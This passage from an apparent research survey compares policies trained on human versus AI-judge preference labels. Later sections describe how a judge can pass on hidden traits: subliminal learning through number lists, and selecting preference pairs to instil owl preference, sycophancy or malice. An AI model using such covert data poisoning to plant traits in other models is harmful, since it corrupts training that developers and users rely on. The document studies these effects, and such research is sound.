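Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels partly explain the fall. They measured how often a new label differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for crowdworkers, 0.43 for the simulated crowd with its reversed labels, and 0.10 for GPT-4. Noisier labels produce a worse reward model, which gives the policy more mistakes to exploit. Randomly reversing labels without using the 13 variants also seemed to cause a fall.

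Replacing people with a language model changes both the average preference and the noise around it. An experimenter who uses consistent AI labels to choose how long to train may train too long on human labels. However, the swap made little difference to the ranking of training methods, with a correlation of 0.98 between the system rankings in the simulated and human versions of the experiment.

### Small judges trained on human labels

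More recent comparisons use much smaller judges. Tao and Li trained policies on labels from four AI judges, and another policy on the original human labels for the same HH-RLHF pairs. The smallest judge was OPT-125M, which Meta released in 2022. The table shows the average reward that a separate reward model gave each 1.3-billion-parameter policy.

| Labels | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Original human labels | 4.63 |
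| OPT-125M | 4.84 |
| Human labels, 39.4% reversed at random | 3.91 |
| No fine-tuning of any kind | 2.2 |

OPT-125M's lead over people is small. When Tao and Li divided the data in five other random ways, the average rewards were 4.81 for OPT-125M's labels and 4.67 for human ones, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The difference is less than one standard error, so it is better described as a tie. The gap was larger with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy, 7.90 against 7.19. GPT-4 evaluated five pairs of policies on 100 prompts and rated them about equally good.

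Reversing human labels at random did far more harm than replacing them with the OPT-125M judge's labels, even though both methods flipped the labels on 39.4% of pairs in the same pool. The resulting policies differed by almost a full point.

Which pairs flipped explains much of this. On the evaluating reward model's scale, the human-chosen response led by an average of 2.27 points where OPT-125M agreed with people, and by only 0.36 where it disagreed. With OPT-125M's labels, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses was therefore still 1.23 points, compared with 1.52 for human labels. Random reversals would cut it to

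$$1.52 \times (1 - 2 \times 0.394) \approx 0.32$$

OPT-125M was trained as a judge on human labels from another part of the same dataset, so its judgments are not independent of human raters. The experiment compares individual raters' choices with a small model's prediction of what such raters usually choose. That prediction can be a better label than one rater's choice. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of picking the response most raters would prefer. A model that always predicted the majority's preference would disagree with 30% of the labels, even though all its predictions would be correct by the majority's standard.

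The three judges trained on this dataset's labels, OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B, gave nearly comparable results. GPT-4, which was only prompted, did worse than OPT-125M. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that a language model can do without human labels, but it suggests that researchers may need fewer of them. In one test, Tao and Li trained OPT-125M on a sixteenth of the data, and the policy trained on its labels still came close to the one trained on human labels.

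The two DPO runs differed in their reference models as well as their labels, because Tao and Li first fine-tuned each policy on the responses that its own labels marked as chosen. Without this fine-tuning, the gap in reward shrank from 0.21 to 0.06, with rewards of 3.83 for OPT-125M's labels and 3.77 for human ones.

### Confident labels, or easier pairs?

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, built on this work by using the small judge's confidence. Their judges, OPT-125M and a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, again learned from human labels on part of the data. Their first experiment kept only the 30% of pairs on which the judge's two scores were furthest apart. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained policy's answer higher than the pre-DPO model's, averaged over three versions of HH-RLHF.

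| Training labels | OPT policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, all pairs | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Small judge's labels, all pairs | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Small judge's labels, most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

When all the pairs were used, training on the small judge's labels worked hardly better than training on human ones. Most of the gain came from dropping pairs. The human-labeled policy was trained on all the pairs, so this comparison doesn't show whether the same selection would have improved it as much.

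When Tao and Li trained only on the pairs where OPT-125M and people agreed, the average reward was 4.78. A random subset of the same size, also with human labels, gave 4.57. Selecting the pairs therefore raised the reward by 0.21 without changing any labels, which equals the advantage of OPT-125M's labels over human labels in the main experiment.

Afzali and colleagues then kept all the pairs and weighted each one's loss by

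$$2\,\sigma(\Delta) - 1$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. A pair counts for nothing if the scores are equal and approaches full weight as they move apart. The main results compare this method with human labels 18 times, across three datasets, two policies and three training losses.

In six of those comparisons, the "human" labels are GPT-4's, because the dataset is binarized UltraFeedback. In the other twelve, the weighted method scored 3.4 points higher than human labels on average, while Tao and Li's unweighted method scored 0.4 points lower. The weighted method also used a more accurate judge, so the weights alone may not explain its higher scores.

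These scores are hard to compare because each is a policy's win rate against a model fine-tuned on chosen responses, and the human and AI labels mark different responses as chosen. If each policy is compared with its own starting model, as the description suggests, a judge that picks worse responses may also produce a weaker baseline for its policy to beat.

When Afzali and colleagues reproduced Tao and Li's OPT-125M judge on HH-RLHF, it agreed with human labels only 52.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet a 13-billion-parameter policy trained on its labels scored 56.7%, compared with 56.9% for one trained on human labels. Either the policies faced different opponents, or the judge's labels captured something that the reward model scores highly but the human raters did not especially favor. Afzali and colleagues report single runs, and testing every policy against the same opponent,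 with several seeds, would help to tell which explanation is right.

Neither study compares models retrained on a current frontier judge's labels with models retrained on human labels. The judges in the 2026 study have at most half a billion parameters, and the strongest judge in Tao and Li's study is GPT-4.

### No human relabeling of UltraFeedback

Nobody appears to have had people relabel UltraFeedback and then retrained a policy on the new labels. The only available evidence is the agreement check by Cui and colleagues, which took just 100 of its 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and the rest from three other sets of prompts. Across all 400 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the three students 68.6% of the time, more often than it agreed with any one of them. Each student agreed with the majority of the other two students and GPT-4 on 60% to 63% of pairs.

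GPT-4 predicted the collective choice of a few people reasonably well, but this can't show what a policy would learn from their choices. People and GPT-4 differed most on reasoning tasks. People declared more ties than GPT-4 when comparing two models' answers to coding, math and logic problems, and an expert who worked out the correct answers got results close to the human raters' results. Human labels might therefore change UltraFeedback most on such problems.

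Cost is one likely reason the experiment is missing. An average UltraFeedback prompt with two responses is about 600 words long. At the rate Lee and colleagues assumed, 11 cents per 50 words, one human label would cost about $1.30, and labeling all 61,135 binarized pairs once would cost about $80,000. Labeling ten thousand pairs would cost about $13,000, which many research groups could afford.

Newer versions of the dataset still rely on AI judges. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses a language model for scale and reproducibility, and states that it does not aim to replace human preferences entirely.

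### Equal win rates can hide different behavior

If one policy beats the starting model on 71 of 100 posts and another beats it on 73, they may both win on as few as 44 of the same posts. A 50–50 split when the two policies are compared directly is just as ambiguous, because they may write almost the same summaries or each may be clearly better on half the posts.

Lee and colleagues read summaries from both policies and found that many were similar. But the policy trained on human labels sometimes made up details, such as an age of 20 for an author who had not given one. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended a summary with "How do I get over this?" when the post had asked no such question.

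Raters then ranked summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without knowing which policy wrote each one. The differences were not statistically significant. But a win rate measured on 70 examples has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the test would miss a true 60–40 preference more than half the time. It remains unclear whether human labels lead to more invented details, or AI labels to clumsier prose.

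For a more systematic comparison, Tao and Li measured how similar each policy's answer to each test prompt was to the response the human rater had chosen. The similarity scores of the human-labeled and AI-labeled policies were moderately correlated ($R^2 = 0.58$). This is weak evidence that the policies behave alike, because a prompt with one obvious answer raises both scores and an unusual prompt lowers both.

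One of their examples shows a difference that an average reward can hide. A user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. One stored reply suggests kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, and the other asks whether the user means health benefits or nutrients. The human rater chose the question and OPT-125M chose the list. The evaluating reward model scored the list 6.82 and the question 3.25. If raters often made such choices, a policy trained on their labels would ask more questions, and its average reward would be lower without showing why. Counting the questions in each policy's answers would be an easy way to check for this.

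### Which people, and what they were asked

Human labels also depend on which raters are chosen. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' labels more than 70% of the time. These raters favored longer answers, and ChatGPT had been instructed to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. This probably helps explain why ChatGPT beat Davinci003 in only 53% of contests, while the 7-billion-parameter policy beat it in 55%.

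Preference labels also depend on the instructions raters are given. In HH-RLHF, the same rater could prefer a reply that explains how to embezzle money when asked for the more informative reply, and reject it when asked for the safer one. An AI judge's labels likewise depend on its prompt, so a comparison between human and AI judges also compares two sets of instructions unless both get the same ones.

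Changing raters changes many labels even when the instructions stay the same. Human raters in the Reddit summary data agree with one another 73% to 77% of the time, so replacing one with another would flip about a quarter of the labels. PaLM 2 flipped a similar share, 22%, on the confident pairs, though those pairs were easier to judge.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge could affect a policy differently from replacing them with other people, since individual raters' differences may cancel out more than a language model's do. An experimenter could test this by having a second group of people label the same pairs and training a third policy on their labels. If the two policies trained on human labels differed from each other as much as the original human-label policy differed from the AI-label one, switching to the AI judge would have changed the policy no more than switching to other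 people.

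## Judges given a known bias

When GPT-4o replaces another judge, not all the differences between the two are known, so an experimenter has to guess which traits to test in the retrained policies. Giving a judge a known bias removes much of the guesswork. The experimenter uses two copies of one model as judges and adds an instruction such as "You love cats" to one of them. If the resulting policies differ in how much they favor cats, the instruction is the likely cause.

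The planted trait need not appear in the training texts. In 2025, Anthropic described subliminal learning, in which a model instructed to love some animal writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists picks up the preference. Two research groups have since tested whether a judge can pass on a preference without writing any of the training text.

### Labels on lists of numbers

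Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the policy and one as the judge. The policy, with no animal in its instructions, wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The judge then computed how probable each list $c$ was after the prompt $x$ under two different instructions, and the score was the difference:

$$\Delta s(c) = \log p(c \mid x, \text{cat instruction}) - \log p(c \mid x, \text{neutral instruction})$$

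A list scores high if the cat instruction makes the judge more likely to write it. The highest-scoring of the five lists became the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected response. Magistrali and colleagues did the same for lions and pandas, and trained a policy for each animal with DPO on up to 30,000 pairs.

They also trained a policy on the same pairs with every label reversed, which is a strict relabeling with a flip rate of 100%. For the control policy, the judge received the neutral instruction both times, which makes every score zero. They therefore paired the most probable of the five lists with the least probable instead. As a result, comparisons with the control involve different texts as well as different labels.

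The test used 50 variants of a multiple-choice question about the policy's favorite animal. The table shows how far DPO shifted the policy's preference for the target animal.

| Animal | Original labels against control | Reversed labels against control | Gap, first round | Gap, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

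The paper describes the test as an average of normalized log-probabilities but gives no unit for these figures, which are more likely percentage points of probability. On a log scale, a gap of 13.34 would mean that one policy gave "cat" about 620,000 times the probability that the other did. That is hard to reconcile with the policy trained on the original labels giving "cat" the higher probability on only 82% of the questions.

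In the first round, the labels moved the preference in the expected direction for all three animals, though barely for pandas. In the second round, each trained policy wrote new lists, the judge scored them, and DPO ran again, but all three gaps shrank. The gaps grew only with supervised fine-tuning, where the policy imitates one list from each pair. They rose from 1.22 to 1.92 for cats, from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions and from 1.35 to 1.92 for pandas. The abstract's description of the effect as growing stronger over successive rounds therefore holds only for supervised fine-tuning.

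### The same bias in a written verdict

Magistrali and colleagues also tried an ordinary judge, which reads the responses and names the better one rather than comparing its own probabilities under two instructions. The policy wrote two lists per prompt, and the judge had to name the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". The researchers asked with the lists in both orders, averaged each answer's probability across the two orders, and trained one policy on the resulting labels and another on the reversed labels.

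The judge had three versions: the original model with the animal instruction, a model that had already acquired the preference through subliminal learning and also had the instruction, and a model with the acquired preference alone. The table gives the share of questions on which the policy trained on the original labels favored the target animal more than the policy trained on the reversed labels did. Successful transfer would give a share above 50%.

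| Judge | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the instruction | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Acquired preference with the instruction | 2% | 84% | 62% |
| Acquired preference alone | 0% | 58% | 70% |

Five of the nine results are the opposite of what was expected. For cats, the policy trained on reversed labels favored cats more than the policy trained on the original labels on nearly every question, whichever version of the judge supplied the labels. When the original model was the judge, both policies also favored cats more than the control did, on 82% of questions with the original labels and on all of them with the reversed labels. Something other than the direction of the labels was raising the preference for cats.

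The original model's verdicts gave a result of 0%, which separates the policies completely but in the wrong direction. Magistrali and colleagues describe this as a failure to separate them. The result could be due to chance, because the 50 questions are rewordings of a single question and their answers tend to move together. Training on any set of labels, even one made by tossing coins, shifts the policy in some direction, and training on the reversed labels shifts it roughly the opposite way. One meaningless set could therefore lead the policy to favor cats on nearly all the questions, and another on nearly none. The paper's error margins don't account for this because they are based only on the number of questions.

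The same problem weakens the positive results, since the paper reports no repeated training runs. All three animals would move in the right direction by chance one time in eight. The size of the gaps for cats and lions is more convincing than their direction, but the paper has no baseline to compare them with. Training on several sets of random labels, and on the same labels reversed, would show how large a gap random labels can produce.

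The two experiments also differed in how the lists were paired. If the scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of five lists differ about twice as much as two lists taken at random, so the judge that gave verdicts had to compare lists that were more alike. Labeling the same two-list pairs by the probability score would show how much of the failure comes from asking for a verdict.

### A judge that scores new responses

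*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with many repeated runs. The policy writes new responses throughout training, so different judges soon score different texts, and the experiment is therefore not a relabeling ablation. It uses group relative policy optimization, in which the policy writes eight responses to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

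The policies, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. Each policy's judge was its own base model, given a favorite animal through either an instruction or fine-tuning on 400 examples. The judge scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list.

Kim and Choi ran the training in pairs. Both runs started from the same parameters and used the same prompts, but one judge favored elephants, for example, and the other tigers. The researchers measured a preference margin $B$, the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 held-out questions. The transfer after 80 training steps is half the difference between the two runs' changes in $B$:

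$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\right)$$

The margin in favor of elephants rose by an average of 0.79 when an elephant-loving judge scored Llama's lists of numbers, and by 0.88 when the tiger-loving judge did. Without the second run, the first increase would have looked like a strong transfer.

Kim and Choi combined two policies, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, which made 48 settings. They dropped two settings in which the policy wrote too few valid lists, and did 8 to 28 pairs of runs in each of the others. They found transfer in 17 settings at a false-discovery rate of 5%, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the reported findings. All 17 transfers were in the direction of the judge's preference, and some involved lists of only numbers.

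The overall pattern is stronger than the evidence for any one setting. At a looser threshold, 22 settings moved toward the judge's animal and two moved away from it, while chance alone would produce about two or three in each direction. Under a stricter correction that allows for any dependence between the tests, ten settings remain significant.

The effects are small. A transfer of 0.035 means the odds of one animal's name against the other's differ by a factor of 1.07 between the two runs. Across the 17 settings, the factor ranged from about 1.02 to 1.18. Kim and Choi also had policies from twelve settings write out their answers. How often the policies chose each animal changed in two of those settings, by less than a percentage point, and neither change was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

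Two further tests examined how the judge's preference reaches the policy. In the first, Kim and Choi replaced each group's eight scores with fixed values that preserved their order, and the transfer did not detectably change in either setting they tried. This is relevant to relabeling because DPO uses only the order of two responses.

In the second test, both judges scored every response, and the researchers split the reward into the average of the two scores and half the difference between them. Training on the average alone lowered $S$ from 0.073 to −0.034 in one setting and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, while the policies moved about as far from their starting point as before. Removing the judges' disagreement therefore removed the transfer, but this result was close to guaranteed because two runs with the same reward can differ only by chance. The −0.034 shows how far chance can move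 $S$ with eight pairs of runs.

Doubling the disagreement is a more demanding test, because anything that really carries the preference should then carry more of it. Doubling it raised $S$ to 0.118 in the first setting and lowered it to 0.045 in the second, but neither change was statistically significant.

### Why so little of the judge's effect depends on the animal

In this design, 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect was the same whichever animal the judge preferred, so swapping the judges reveals only the remaining 0.4% to 4%. A list's score depends mainly on how probable the list already is, and a judge built from the policy's base model ranks lists in nearly the same order as the policy's probabilities do. Under either judge, the policy learns the required format and drifts toward its most typical lists.

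That remainder shifts the policy's preference only if it meets a condition that Kim and Choi call absorption. Suppose the elephant judge gives slightly higher scores to lists with large numbers, so training makes such lists more probable. This may also make the word "elephant" more probable, depending on how the policy's parameters connect the two. In another model, training toward the same lists might make "tiger" more probable, or neither animal.

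For the first training step, this can be written as a sum over the policy's responses:

$$\Delta S \propto \sum_c d(c)\,k(c)$$

Here $d(c)$ is half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores for response $c$, and $k(c)$ measures how much making $c$ more probable would move the policy toward elephants. The judges determine $d(c)$ and the policy determines $k(c)$, much as the labels and the policy determine separate factors in the DPO gradient. If $d(c)$ and $k(c)$ are unrelated, the terms cancel and the preference does not change.

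Kim and Choi measured the alignment between $d$ and $k$ before training as the correlation between them. Across 35 settings, this alignment, averaged over several wordings or fine-tuned copies of each judge, had a correlation of 0.49 with the eventual transfer. Initial alignment is therefore a rough guide at best. The setting where it was strongest, at 0.42, showed almost no transfer over 16 pairs of runs. The alignment can change or even reverse as training changes the policy.

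The judges' scores differed in mundane ways. When scoring invented words, each judge favored strings that shared letters with the name of the animal in its instruction. When scoring numbers, each judge favored larger or smaller values depending on the animal named, but this bias was unrelated to the real animal's size.

Changing "You love" to "You hate" in the judge's instruction largely preserved these number biases. When Kim and Choi retrained with the "hate" instruction, the policy still moved toward the named animal in three of six settings, compared with five of six for "love". Much of the apparent effect of telling the judge it loves an animal therefore comes from naming the animal.

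The experimenters also gave both judges the same wording and changed only which animal each one liked, as in "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the reverse. The animal-specific difference between the judges' scores fell to a fifth of its former size or less. So even when experimenters plant a bias themselves, they know how the judges' prompts differ but not every effect of that difference on the scores. Matching the wording is an easy precaution for any such experiment.

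### Judges from another model

Kim and Choi repeated all 46 settings with a judge from the other model family, so that Qwen scored Llama's lists and Llama scored Qwen's. They detected no transfer in any of these settings, or in 16 other tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, half of which came from the policy's own family.

The new judges' scores still reflected their favorite animals. But on the same lists, the preferences that distinguished one animal's judge from the other's correlated at most 0.12 with those of the policy's base model. The other models' biases favored different lists, which had little connection to animals in the policy being trained.

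The comparison with other families used eight pairs of runs per setting, while every transfer in the main experiment was based on at least 16, so the comparison may have missed some weak effects. Pooled over all the settings, however, same-model judges had a clearly larger effect. Anthropic found a similar limit when the biased model wrote the training text. Models trained on number lists generated by a different base model did not reliably pick up the animal preference, although GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint.

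Most of the relabeling experiments in earlier sections used judges and policies from different families, so this kind of hidden transfer probably doesn't explain their results. It is a more realistic concern when a model judges responses for a copy of itself.

Kim and Choi also tested traits less harmless than a favorite animal. They instructed judges to value being rude, harsh or persuasive, in 12 settings with 40 pairs of runs each. The policy still wrote only invented words or numbers. By the end of training, its description of its own manner had moved toward the judge's trait in four settings and away from it in two. These were again small shifts in very small models. The answer probabilities implied a change of at most one percentage point in how often the policy would choose a given manner.

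### Political stance in ordinary text

When responses are meaningful, a judge can pass on a bias without a hidden channel, because the two responses can visibly differ in the trait, as they did in the bold-section experiment by Geng and colleagues.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable experiment on political views in *Value Drifts*. They took 9,453 prompts on contested topics such as immigration and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write one response in favor of a position and one against it. They made one set of labels with the supportive responses as chosen, and a second set with every label reversed. A judge with a firm political view would have produced much the same labels, though no individual judge read the pairs. GPT-4o then classified the trained models' answers to new questions as supporting, neutral or opposing.

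A 3-billion-parameter Llama model already leaned toward supporting immigration before this training. DPO on the supportive labels strengthened that stance considerably, with a reported shift of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the labels reversed, the policy moved only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance. (The paper gives 0.46 for this case but labels it as a change in support, probably by mistake, so the exact size is unclear.)

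The DPO formula suggests why reversing every label may not reverse the position a policy favors. Preference training multiplies the reference model's odds of supporting a position. If that model supports the position in 80% of its responses and opposes it in the rest, its odds are 4 to 1. Training on labels that multiply these odds by 3 raises support to 92%. Training on the reversed labels divides the odds by 3, which still leaves support at 57%. A planted bias will look stronger where it agrees with what the policy already tends to write, so an experimenter should test the bias in both directions.

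The training method mattered as much as the labels, so a clear bias in a judge's labels can have little effect on the policy. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a reward model and used reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the supportive stance changed by 0.00 with one set of labels and −0.02 with the other. With SimPO, the supportive labels shifted it by 0.15.

Bhatia and colleagues also looked for political differences in existing data. In most pairs from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected responses took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style. DPO on UltraFeedback shifted no stance by more than 0.13 on the three topics they list, although SimPO shifted one by 0.27. If a judge with a strong political bias relabeled UltraFeedback, that bias might therefore affect few pairs, and the judge's preferences about length or tone would affect far more.

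*PoliTune* (2024) used DPO on a right-leaning preference dataset to move Llama3-8B to the right on the Political Compass, a questionnaire about economic and social views. This shows that preference data can shift a model's political views, but it doesn't isolate the judge's effect because the texts changed too.

### A bias planted by choosing which pairs to keep

Filtering a pool can also plant a hidden preference without changing any labels. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced logit-linear selection, which scores existing preference pairs and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Apart from adjustments for length, a pair's score is $\Delta s$ for the chosen response minus $\Delta s$ for the rejected one, where $\Delta s$ is the same change in log-probability that Magistrali and colleagues used. The pairs it keeps are those whose existing labels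 agree best with the planted preference.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, applied this to 1.55 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, with the instruction "You really love owls." They kept about 37,000 pairs, cut each response to its first 20 tokens, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model with DPO. The trained models put owls in their stories more often than the untrained model, which did so in 0.5% of its stories.

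Only 48% of the original pairs had positive scores, so an owl-loving judge that relabeled the whole pool by this score would reverse about half the labels, and anyone who checked the flip rate would notice. Selecting pairs instead of relabeling them instills the same preference without flipping any labels.

Whether the policies acquired the preference depended heavily on the training settings. On another dataset, raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the transfer, while at 0.02 the policies barely acquired the preference. This is surprising because a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference model. In a related experiment without preference pairs, Feng and colleagues trained models on number lists from a cat-loving model. The trained model named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time when they updated all the parameters, and 87% of the time when they restricted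 the update to a very small set of directions. A judge swap that has no effect with one training setup could therefore have one with another.

The method also works for more serious traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs to match an instruction to be extremely sycophantic, and separately selected pairs for malice. DPO on either selection raised the intended trait more than DPO on a random subset.

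Here the preference also passed to policies built on different models, unlike in Kim and Choi's experiment. The most likely reason is that real text contains faint but meaningful traces of a trait, which other models can also learn from. This case is more relevant to ordinary judges, which nearly always label meaningful text.

### Labels or written feedback

Some judges have an identifiable bias that nobody planted, such as GPT-4's tendency to favor its own responses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether other models learn this bias from GPT-4's annotations. They trained judges rather than chat policies, fine-tuning one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on comparisons annotated by GPT-4 and another on the same comparisons annotated by GPT-3.5. Each annotation included a label and written feedback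 explaining it.

The main test used pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed response and another model had written a better one. A judge that favors GPT-4's style will tend to choose the flawed response. Liu and colleagues repeated the training on only the comparisons that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had labeled the same way, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the feedback.

| Training dataset | Annotator | Accuracy, all comparisons | Accuracy, identical labels only |
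|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 23.0% |
| AutoJ-pairwise | GPT-4 | 18.2% | 18.0% |
| Preference Collection | GPT-3.5 | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| Preference Collection | GPT-4 | 25.3% | 24.7% |

The judge trained on GPT-4's annotations was always more easily misled, even though it agreed better with people on ordinary comparisons. The difference remained when the labels were identical, so the written feedback must carry much of the bias.

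The evidence that the labels contribute is weaker. Liu and colleagues conclude that they do because the gap between annotators narrowed once the labels matched. The gap narrowed from 8.7 to 5.0 points with AutoJ-pairwise, where GPT-3.5's judge got worse and GPT-4's hardly changed, but it widened from 6.1 to 7.3 points with Preference Collection. Filtering also removes the more contested comparisons and leaves less training data, which could raise or lower the scores.

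A model trained on a judge's explanations may pick up more of that judge's preferences than a policy in a relabeling ablation, which gets only the judge's labels.

### Length, safety and the missing experiment

Length would be an obvious bias to give a judge, because it is easy to measure and many judges already have it. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) examined length bias in reward models and found that, on two of its datasets, most of the improvement in reward from reinforcement learning came from longer responses. The bias was already in the preference data, so the study can't show the effect of a known change of judge.

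Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, planted a length bias by changing the responses. They started with pairs of math answers in which the chosen answer was correct and the rejected one wrong. They had GPT-4o rephrase the correct answer without adding information, then appended the rephrasing to the original. They trained judges on data with different shares of these padded pairs and tested them on pairs in which the wrong answer was padded instead.

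When more than about a third of the training pairs were padded, judges that also wrote out their reasons resisted the bias better than judges that gave only a verdict. Ye and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these judges, so it is unknown whether the policy's answers would also be less biased.

Nobody appears to have given an ordinary judge a planted length or safety bias, had it relabel a pool such as UltraFeedback without changing the prompts or responses, and retrained a policy on the result. The experiment would be fairly cheap. One judge could label the same pairs under two rubrics that differ by a single sentence, such as an instruction to prefer the shorter of two equally good answers. The experimenter could then train several policies per rubric and compare the lengths of their answers, or their refusal rates if the sentence concerned safety. Training on a third set of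 labels, with as many flipped at random as the added sentence had flipped, would show how much of any change came from the planted bias and how much from weaker training.

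## What a swap can and cannot attribute to the judge

A bias planted in the judge gives the experimenter an obvious behavior to measure, such as answer length. With an ordinary change of judge, the experimenter has to choose a behavior before asking how much of it comes from the judge.

### The quantity a swap estimates

Let $m(\pi)$ be a number that measures the chosen behavior in a policy $\pi$, such as its average answer length or the share of harmless requests it refuses. A relabeling ablation with judges A and B estimates

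$$\Delta_m = \mathbb{E}[m(\pi_A)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\pi_B)]$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are policies trained on the two judges' labels. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that chance decides during training, such as the order of the pairs. Both policies share a preference pool, a starting model and a training recipe, and changing any of these may change $\Delta_m$.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, make a similar argument about data influence, the study of how individual training examples affect a model. They define influence only relative to a behavior, a change to the data and a training process. On a small image classifier, where they could compute the effects accurately, changing one of these often changed which examples mattered most. For instance, ranking examples by their effect on the classifier's raw score for a class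 gave a very different order from ranking them by their effect on its loss. Two estimates of a judge's effect can likewise disagree because they measure different behaviors. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, training on GPT-4o's labels gave a higher TruthfulQA score but a lower AlpacaEval score than training on the size rule's labels.

$\Delta_m$ is a difference, so it leaves out any habit that both judges reward equally. Suppose the starting model writes 200 words per answer and the two trained policies write 300 and 295. The swap yields a difference of 5 words, even if both sets of labels strongly favored long answers. In Kim and Choi's experiment, at least 96% of the judges' effect was common to both.

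Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found a bias of this kind in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both tended to pick the longer of two HH-RLHF replies even when the human rater had picked the shorter. On a measure of how much a judge's agreement with human raters depends on whether they chose the longer reply, GPT-3.5 scored 0.428 and GPT-4 scored 0.328. Swapping one judge for the other could reveal the effect of the 0.1 difference in their scores, but not the effect of the bias they share.

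Shared habits may be common among newer judges too. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had 14 language models compare 2,430 pairs of answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The models agreed with one another (kappa 0.445) much more than they agreed with people (kappa 0.128). Judges were much closer to people where the answer was checkable. In a second dataset, judges' scores for meeting verifiable task requirements correlated at 0.418 with a human rater's, close to the 0.474 between two human raters. A swap between two language models is therefore most likely to miss a shared habit on subjective questions.

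### What changes along with the judge

An ablation described as replacing GPT-4o with Claude often changes other things too. Each model may have its own prompt, rubric and sampling temperature. The experimenter also needs a rule for ties and, when rebuilding pairs, a rule for choosing which responses to pair.

These details can matter as much as the model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models on 29 pairs of good, closely matched responses. The models' majority verdicts over 50 trials differed on 24% of the pairs. On ten of the questions, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 25% of cases. Rewording the prompt therefore changed about the same share of verdicts as switching models, although with so few questions either figure could easily be off by ten points. When *AIR* used UltraFeedback's prompts, changing only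 the judge's instructions lowered the trained policy's average score from 42.7 to 40.7.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models with several judging procedures. One procedure asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on several criteria, repeated the comparison with the responses in the opposite order, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people on MT-Bench by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much cheaper model, reached 71.0% with the same procedure. Replacing Claude with Gemini under this procedure would therefore have added 1.5 points, much less than Claude gained from the change of procedure.

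The simplest way to isolate the judge model's effect is to change only that model. This may put a model at a disadvantage if it needs a different judging prompt. An experimenter can instead give each model the prompt that suits it best, but any effect is then due to the model and prompt together. Testing both models with both prompts separates the effects and takes four training runs per seed.

### Response texts and the starting model

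Preference judges choose between responses they didn't write. *DCRM* (2025) sorts preference datasets by where the responses came from and how they were labeled. In datasets such as UltraFeedback, the two responses in a pair usually come from different models, so a judge that picks the better answer often also picks one model's style over another's. If GPT-4 wrote the best answer to many prompts, any competent judge's labels would push the policy toward GPT-4's phrasing and layout. When the same model writes both responses, the labels can't favor one model's style over another's.

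Texts can also carry traits that have little to do with their apparent subject. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave teacher models a preference for one demographic group's opinions. Student models picked up this preference from the teachers' answers to ordinary tasks, though the data contained no opinion questions. In strict relabeling, a trait that all the responses share cannot by itself explain a difference between the policies. But if each policy first imitates the responses its judge chose, as in Tao and Li's experiment, the texts can influence the two policies differently before DPO begins.

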